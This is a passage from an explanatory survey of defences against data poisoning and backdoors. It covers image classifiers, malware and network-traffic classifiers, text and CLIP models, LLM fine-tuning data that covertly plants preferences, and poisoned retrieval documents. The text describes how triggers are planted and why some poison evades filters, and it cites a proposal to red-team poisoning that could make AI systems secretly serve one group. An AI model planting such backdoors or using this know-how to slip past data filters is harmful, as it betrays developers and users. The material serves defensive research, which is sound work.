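A trace by itself is also not evidence of poison. TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the data from collections with no poison, and 20% when the collection mixed several sources.

### Subsets that generalise only to themselves

A defender can test what a model learns from samples instead of measuring the distances between them, as Jin and colleagues proposed in 2021. They call two sets of samples incompatible if adding one to the training data does not improve performance on the other. For example, a network trained only on stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit" should be poor at recognising genuine speed-limit signs, and training on genuine signs should not teach a network to label stickered stop signs "speed limit".

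To measure how well a set fits together, they train a model on a random part of it, for example half, and calculate the error on the whole set. They prove that if clean and poisoned data are incompatible in every combination of subsets, the smallest set with the lowest possible error contains only clean or only poisoned data. Checking every subset is impossible in practice, so their algorithm searches for subsets with low error.

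1. Train the network on a random sample from the current set.
2. Calculate the loss of every sample and keep those with the lowest loss.
3. Repeat, keeping a smaller share as the search proceeds, until the set reaches a chosen size.
4. Set this subset aside and search the remaining data in the same way.
5. Train a new model on each subset and let it vote for every subset on which it is right more than half the time. A vote counts in proportion to the size of the voter's own subset.
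6. Keep the subsets that receive more than half of the possible votes.

Suppose the search divides 1,000 samples into two clean subsets of 400 and 450 and a poisoned subset of 150. The clean subsets vote for themselves and each other, so each receives 850 votes. The poisoned subset receives only its own 150, and the defender discards it.

Jin and colleagues tested the defence in 165 scenarios on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. They counted the defence as successful when the trigger changed fewer than 1% of test predictions from right to wrong.

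| Dataset and attack | Successful defences |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch, one source class | 22 of 24 |
| CIFAR-10, patch, all other classes as sources | 12 of 12 |
| CIFAR-10, patch, all-to-all | 8 of 12 |
| CIFAR-10, small picture as trigger | 12 of 24 |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 41 of 45 |
| GTSRB, patch | 17 of 24 |
| GTSRB, small picture as trigger | 22 of 24 |

The method succeeded 134 times in total. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from about 93% to 91%. Of three older defences, including Activation Clustering and spectral signatures, the best succeeded in only 5 of 24 cases on the attacks in the first row. Unlike a k-means search, the method did worse with more poison, succeeding in 50 of 55 scenarios when the attacker poisoned 5% of a source class and in 36 of 55 at 20%.

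The vote requires most of the data to be clean, and the proof requires complete incompatibility. Jin and colleagues proved that one constructed attack on a linear classifier meets this condition, but for neural networks they could only measure incompatibility. Adding poison lowered overall accuracy on the clean data, but in the clean-label attack, accuracy rose on the poisoned class and fell on the others, so the clean and poisoned data did not hinder each other in every class.

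### Learning the backdoor on purpose

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, note that networks usually learn a backdoor more easily than the genuine task. Their method, HARVEY, therefore trains a reference model to learn the backdoor and little else. Samples that this model fits well are probably poisoned.

HARVEY measures the fit with a loss called reverse cross-entropy, which for a single given label reduces to

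loss = C × (1 - probability that the model gives to the label)

where C is a positive constant. The loss always lies between 0 and C, so the method can split the data at C/2 without knowing how much poison there is. This amounts to asking whether the reference model gives the label a probability above one half.

1. Train an ordinary network briefly and mark the half of the data with the lowest loss as suspicious.
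2. Train a new reference model on the suspicious samples, and make it unlearn the others by increasing its loss on them.
3. Split the whole dataset again at C/2. Use the lowest-loss half of the suspicious samples for the next round, and repeat.
4. Use the reference model from the first round to rescue clean samples that the final one still marks as suspicious.
5. Train the final network on the data that remain.

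The fourth step is necessary because the final reference model is biased towards the attacker's class. It might give the label "speed limit" a probability of 0.98 for a stickered stop sign and 0.90 for a genuine speed-limit sign, and so mark both. The first reference model still has some ability to recognise real signs, so it can separate many of the stickered signs from the genuine ones.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY against six attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes. HARVEY found at least 98.5% of the poisoned samples every time, and attack success after the defence was at most 1.83%. Five of the attacks poisoned 10% of the data and had a single target class, so on CIFAR-10 about half of that class was poisoned. This does not affect HARVEY, because it does not choose between clusters by size.

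The defence discards some clean data. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, only 66% of the images it removed were poisoned on average. With 5,000 poisoned images, that means losing about 2,600 clean ones, or 6% of the clean data (own calculation). Average accuracy was still 93.6%, compared with 93.7% without a defence. Training took 0.95 hours instead of 0.52.

HARVEY depends on the backdoor being easy to learn, and the six attacks fit this assumption because each has one target class. Hou and colleagues found that networks learn all-to-all and untargeted attacks much less readily, so the first split might not favour the poison in those attacks (own inference). Ordinary labelling mistakes also tend to have a high loss, so HARVEY would probably leave them in the data.

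Poison could also be hard to find when it is very rare. The first suspicious set is the half of the data with the lowest loss, so it is at most 20% poison when 10% of the data is poisoned, and at most 0.6% when 0.3% is (own calculation). Guo, Demontis and colleagues did not test HARVEY, but they found that at 0.3% poison another loss-based defence, PIPD, flagged between 59% and 99% of the clean images whenever it caught most of the poisoned ones.

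## Does the approach work outside image classification?

Most of the evidence comes from images, although clustering has also found poisoned samples among film reviews and recordings of spoken commands. Security data usually has classes, but many security classifiers are not neural networks and so have no activations to cluster. Collections of captioned images and the text used to train language models often have no classes to cluster within.

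### Malware and network traffic

A security classifier typically sorts samples into two classes, benign and malicious. An attacker who wants malicious files or traffic to pass as benign often cannot control the labels, so they plant harmless samples that contain a trigger. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence against this kind of clean-label attack that needs no verified samples and works with any type of classifier. The classifiers use hand-made features, such as the number of connections a computer opens in 30 seconds.

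1. Train a decision tree on the data and keep only the features that influence its decisions most. Severi and colleagues kept 4 of about 1,100 features for network traffic and 16 of about 2,300 for Windows programs.
2. Cluster the benign samples on these features with OPTICS, a density-based algorithm that determines the number of clusters itself.
3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a classifier on it together with all the malicious samples.
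4. Calculate the classifier's average loss on each remaining cluster and admit the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss. Retrain and repeat until 80% of the clusters are in the training set.
5. Discard the other clusters, or patch their samples by overwriting the most important features with values from admitted samples.

Choosing features by their importance for classification does not contradict the earlier warning about macro F1, because the labels in this attack are correct and a trigger has to use influential features to change the classifier's decision. An attacker could mix in less important features to avoid detection, though Severi and colleagues expect this would weaken the attack.

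The fourth step uses a classifier's loss to find the poison, instead of assuming that the small cluster is poisoned. That assumption would be useless here, because OPTICS found about 700 clusters in one experiment, most of them small. A classifier that has never seen the trigger should have a high loss on a poisoned cluster. In that experiment, training on other high-loss clusters hardly reduced this loss, and only training on the poisoned cluster itself did. Testing every cluster separately would have required about 700 models, while adding 5% at a time requires about 16 (own calculation).

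Severi and colleagues tested the defence on CTU-13, a network traffic dataset that includes traffic from a botnet, a group of infected computers controlled by an attacker. The table gives results for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

| Poisoned share of data | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, discarding | Attack success, patching | F1, discarding | F1, patching |
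|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.859 | 0.906 |
| 0.5% | 85.8% | 6.5% | 11.0% | 0.948 | 0.932 |
| 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 0.954 | 0.934 |
| 2% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 0.871 | 0.926 |
| 5% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 0.965 | 0.953 |

Discarding stops the attack more reliably, but it also removes rare kinds of legitimate traffic. Patching has a higher average F1, 0.930 against 0.920, although discarding has the higher F1 at three of the five poisoning rates (own calculation).

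The defence did much worse with a neural network. Severi and colleagues report that, after discarding, F1 was only 0.46 to 0.65 and 11% to 32% of the poison remained in the training set. With gradient boosting and a stealthier trigger that imitates normal traffic, 31% to 65% of the poison remained. They consider this less serious because that trigger is less effective.

On 60,000 Windows programs from the EMBER malware dataset, discarding cut attack success from 98.7% to 6.2% when 4% of the data was poisoned, but only from 59.4% to 21.0% at 2%. With patching, attack success at 2% rose to 68.2%. When Severi and colleagues instead discarded the clusters whose loss dropped unusually sharply after they were added to the training data, attack success at 2% fell to 6.4%. On network traffic, the same rule preserved accuracy better but left attack success relatively high, so the better rule depends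 on the data.

Severi and colleagues also ran older defences on the neural network for botnet traffic. Activation Clustering did not identify the poison at any poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Its suspicious clusters contained only 20 to 100 samples, whereas the data contained 7,152 poisoned samples at the highest rate. At that rate, the spectral method removed 1,000 samples, of which about 54 were poisoned. Removing 1,000 samples at random would have caught about 50 (own calculation).

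Severi and colleagues attribute these failures to the small, fully connected networks used in security, whose activations differ from those of image networks. The low share of poisoned samples may also have contributed. Most of the rates they tested are below the roughly 4% that k-means needed in the earlier calculation when the gap was five standard deviations, so k-means may have split off a few extreme values instead of the poisoned samples (own inference).

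### Showing the analyst which feature differs

A suspicious cluster of network records is harder to inspect than a mosaic of road signs. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, therefore cluster records by the reasons for the network's decision. Their method applies to networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output zero for negative ones. For any single input, such a network behaves like a linear function, so each feature makes a separate contribution to the output:

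contribution of a feature = slope × value of the feature

The slope is the rate at which the output changes with that feature, and it can differ from one input to the next.

In an invented example, positive contributions push the output towards "malicious". An ordinary benign record might get -2 from its number of connections and almost nothing from any other feature. A malicious record with the trigger might get +3 from its number of connections and -8 from the trigger feature, so the network classifies it as benign. Malicious records with the trigger can differ in many ways, but the same feature decides the outcome for all of them, so their feature contributions should be similar.

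Høyheim and colleagues take the feature contributions for all the records that the network classifies as benign, reduce their dimensions and cluster them with HDBSCAN. They treat the largest cluster as normal. For every other cluster, they rank the features by the squared difference between each feature's average contribution in that cluster and its average in the largest one. An analyst then checks the top-ranked features.

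The trigger in their first experiment was a value of 66 for the maximum time-to-live, a counter in network packets that limits how far they can travel. In the original data, this feature was always between 62 and 64. They put the trigger into 1% of the records, half of them malicious, and relabelled the malicious ones as benign. Clustering produced two groups, and the maximum time-to-live was the feature that differed most between them. All 3,233 records in the smaller group had the value 66, and only three in the larger group did.

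A two-feature trigger was a little harder to isolate. The smaller cluster again contained only records with the trigger, but it held 88% of them, compared with 99.9% in the first experiment (own calculation).

The same analysis makes it possible to repair the network without retraining. Høyheim and colleagues delete any connection from the trigger feature to the first hidden layer if the suspicious cluster uses it often. In the first experiment, this raised accuracy on malicious records with the trigger from 5.2% to 90.9%, while accuracy on those without it fell only from 91.3% to 90.9%.

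These results also show that overall accuracy can change little under an attack, even when the test set contains the trigger. Before the repair, adding the trigger to every test record reduced overall accuracy only from 99.3% to 97.8%, because malicious records are rare. The unweighted average of the two classes' accuracies fell from 95% to 53% (own calculation). Macro F1 would also have revealed the damage, but a defender would rarely have a test set that contains the trigger.

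Høyheim and colleagues used one synthetic dataset and planted the triggers themselves. The value 66 never occurred in the clean data, so simply counting each feature's values might also have revealed it (own inference). A trigger made from common values would be a harder test. Høyheim and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or correlated features, so someone who knows network traffic has to decide whether a difference is suspicious.

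### Clustering text embeddings

The best-known clustering defence for text is CUBE, which Cui and others introduced in 2022. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) describes CUBE as learning an embedding (a list of numbers) for each text, clustering the embeddings, and filtering out suspicious clusters. Like Activation Clustering, CUBE relies on the poisoned samples forming a small, compact cluster.

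Chapagain and colleagues use CUBE as the first step in repairing a poisoned model. They look for words or phrases that are unusually common in the texts CUBE flags, and treat these as the likely trigger. They then train the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. In their experiments, they put triggers into 10% of the texts outside the target class and relabelled those texts as the target class. If the classes are equally large, ε is about 9% for the film reviews, which have two classes, and 23% for the news articles, which have four (own calculation). Both values should suit a search for small clusters.

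The repair beat the strongest competing method on the main measure in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. But Chapagain and colleagues did not measure the precision, recall or F1 of the detection step, so the results are only limited evidence of how well CUBE itself works. In one combination, where the trigger was a rare sentence structure, the repaired model's accuracy on triggered news articles was still 31.7 points below that of a model trained on clean data. Without detection scores, we can't tell whether CUBE missed the poison or the repair failed.

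CUBE has also performed poorly with models that write free-form answers. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) reports that CUBE misclassified many clean samples in WebQA, a set of questions and answers, and that its clusters had a negative silhouette score. The paper proposes a competing method, GraCeFul, so an independent comparison would be useful. Still, the result suggests that a method that works for classifying reviews or news won't necessarily work for question answering.

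### Captioned images: when rare poison stands out

CLIP trains a pair of networks on images and their captions, so that an image and a matching caption get similar features. The training data has no fixed classes. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on the 2.3 million image-caption pairs they could still download from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. A backdoor with a patch trigger worked every time when only 0.01% of the pairs were poisoned, or about 230 (own calculation).

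K-means would miss such a tiny group, but Huang and colleagues found that its rarity makes it easier to detect with another method. The poisoned images share a trigger, so CLIP places them close together and far from the clean images. Their detector draws a random batch, for example of 1,024 images, and compares images only within it. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a poisoned image has a 90% chance of being the only one in its batch (own calculation), in which case its nearest neighbours are all clean images that are far away.

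One score they use, the simplified local outlier factor, compares the space around an image with the space around its neighbours. Let d(q) be the distance from image q to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch. Then

score of q = average of d(q) / d(o) over the k nearest neighbours o

Suppose k is 16, a poisoned image is at distance 6 from its sixteenth-nearest neighbour, and the corresponding distance for each of its neighbours is 2. The image's score is then 3, while an image in an evenly filled region would score about 1.

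The table gives the AUC of this score for two types of image network, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Blended picture | 0.999 | 0.884 |
| Clean-label patch | 0.971 | 0.715 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.987 | 0.862 |

The detector did worse with the vision transformer, although the clean-label attack succeeded only 19% of the time against that model. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any other network on what remains. Checking the dataset took about 15 minutes on four graphics processors.

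An AUC near 1 still leaves many false alarms when poison is this rare. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and retrained the network. With 230 poisoned pairs, that removes about 1,000 pairs for each poisoned one (own calculation). Attack success fell below 1% in most cases. Removing 1% was enough for the patch, and 5% was enough for the other triggers. The 10% cut hardly changed accuracy, partly because some of the removed images were useless, such as notices that an image was no longer available. A carefully checked dataset would contain fewer useless images to remove.

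As the poisoning rate rises, a poisoned image is more likely to have other poisoned images nearby. At a rate of 1%, each batch of 1,024 would contain about ten poisoned images. Huang and colleagues report that detection still works at rates up to 10%, but the distances around poisoned images shrink sharply. The defender should therefore choose k larger than the number of poisoned samples likely to be in a batch (own inference).

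This success seems to conflict with the experiments by Li and colleagues described earlier, in which a combined density measure missed nearly all the poison. The results may differ because Li and colleagues measured density with separate, pretrained networks, whereas Huang and colleagues used a network trained on the poisoned data, which had learned to respond to the trigger. The attacks also differed, so the choice of network may be only part of the explanation (own inference).

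The same approach might help within a class. If 30 of 1,000 samples are poisoned, a random batch of 100 contains about three. A poisoned sample's tenth-nearest neighbour in the batch would then almost certainly be clean, and if that neighbour were far away, the poisoned sample would get a high score. K-means would probably miss the 30 poisoned samples, as the earlier calculation showed. This use of the approach is untested, and it would not help if the poisoned samples lay close to the clean ones.

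Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on the unmodified CC3M dataset. The highest-scoring samples included 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with identical captions, about 0.03% of the dataset. They used their own CLIP network to reconstruct a pattern that acts as a trigger for this caption, and the pattern worked on 92% of test images. They repeated this on a publicly available model trained on a related, larger collection, with 99% success. Nobody appears to have planted these pictures, but a defender would still have reason to remove them.

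### Language-model data without classes

Clustering within a class relies on samples with the same label having something in common. Training text for a language model may have no labels, in which case the defender needs another way to group similar samples. Task, source or topic could replace the label, but these are my own suggestions, and none of the studies discussed here compared them.

In data that teaches a model to follow instructions, the defender could use the task in place of a class label. They could group all the translations, or all the requests that the model is supposed to refuse, and look for a distinct subset. The kind of response is even closer to a class label, because the response is what the model learns to produce. If most refusals follow dangerous requests but a small cluster follows harmless questions that share an odd phrase, that cluster is worth inspecting.

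Grouping by source makes sense because an attacker often controls particular websites or contributors. But if every document from a website is poisoned, the group has no clean samples for comparison, so the defender would have to compare whole sources. Grouping by topic could place a false claim next to true ones about the same subject, but the embeddings may represent the subject and writing style much more strongly than the error.

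The choice of group also determines what share of its documents are poisoned. If an attacker planted 250 documents, they would make up 0.0025% of a collection of ten million, but about 5% of a group that contained all of them and 5,000 clean documents (own calculation). Grouping would not help if the planted documents were spread evenly over many groups.

In *Insider Training*, a 2025 study from the AI safety research programme LASR Labs, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tested filters on fine-tuning data, which developers use to adapt an existing language model to a purpose. In the test scenario, the official purpose was to make answers shorter, but an attacker inside the company also wanted the model to favour either turkeys or the United Kingdom.

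One version of the attack used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its answers. The attacker influenced the scores and made a quarter or half of the 500 prompts steer the model towards the target. The table gives the share of poisoned prompts each filter found, followed by the share of clean prompts it removed.

| Filter | Turkeys, 25% poison | UK, new prompts, 25% poison | UK, existing prompts, 50% poison |
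|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 7% / 11% | 7% / 11% | 8% / 12% |
| Review by a language model | 19% / 0% | 7% / 3% | 23% / 16% |
| Unusual word frequencies | 32% / 1% | 11% / 1% | 6% / 3% |
| Similarity of embeddings | 68% / 1% | 6% / 0% | 11% / 0% |

The embedding filter looks for samples that are closer to others in the suspect dataset than to a clean reference set. It worked well only when the topic was turkeys, perhaps because that topic is rare. Turkeys appear in 0.1% of the clean samples, while the UK appears in 2.2%. In the UK experiments, the filters weakened the attack no more than random removal did, so the drop may have been due to chance.

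The other version used 10,000 short answers written by a model instructed to like the target. The attacker removed all explicit references to the target. The filters discarded between 2% and 16% of these answers, and the attack worked as well as before. Every answer was poisoned, so the ones that remained were too, and there was no clean majority to compare them with. More generally, some poisoned datasets have survived strong filtering.

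Clean data can look just as unusual as poison. Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests, and Draganov and colleagues found that a clean set of such requests forms its own cluster beside ordinary instructions. When they adjusted the word-frequency filter to wrongly remove 10% of ordinary clean data, it removed 77.6% of this set, while the embedding filter removed 13.6%. They recommend considering the purpose of the training, since a cluster of harmful requests would be normal in data for teaching refusals but suspicious in data for teaching shorter answers.

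### Experiments with an attacker who adapts

Most clustering studies test a defence on attacks designed without knowledge of it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, is mainly about poisoning that makes a highly capable future AI system secretly serve one person or group. It proposes a more demanding test, in which one team of researchers would try to plant such behaviour and another would try to detect or remove it.

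The defenders would start with the best available methods and leave them unchanged while the attackers looked for a way around them. If the attackers failed, they would get more access, such as permission to add more data or to test their poison against the filter. Once an attack succeeded, it would stay fixed while the defenders improved their methods. If the defenders still could not win reliably, the researchers would look for the cheapest additional security measure that would let them.

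Forethought distinguishes three situations. In Plan A, a company audits its trained models, prevents anyone from secretly replacing them, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data. Plan B lacks the record, and Plan C has only the audits. Forethought suggests spending about 40% of additional research effort on Plan A, 55% on Plan B and 5% on Plan C.

Clustering the training data fits Plan A best, because the defender can only search data that the company has recorded. Grouping by source would also require a reliable record of where each document came from (own inference). Forethought asks which filtering methods can cheaply remove many kinds of dangerous poison without making the model less capable or raising more false alarms. It also suggests that companies may need to keep how their filters work secret if attackers benefit greatly from testing against them.

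### Retrieved documents: when the poison is the majority

Some language models retrieve relevant documents from a collection before answering a question. An attacker can plant documents written to match a particular question, so that the model repeats a false answer. GuardRAG, a defence from 2026, filters the retrieved documents before the model uses them, removing a large, compact cluster of highly relevant ones. Most of the defences described so far remove a small cluster instead.

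The difference comes from how the defender obtains the samples. Suppose an attacker adds six documents to a collection of one million, a negligible share. If the system retrieves the ten documents that best match the question, all six may be among those ten, making the retrieved set 60% contaminated. A rule that removes the smaller cluster would then delete the four genuine documents and keep the attacker's six (own example).

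Removing the large cluster has the opposite risk. Ten accurate news reports about the same event would also be similar to one another and relevant to a question about it. A filter based only on a cluster's size, compactness and relevance could discard good evidence because the sources agree (own inference).
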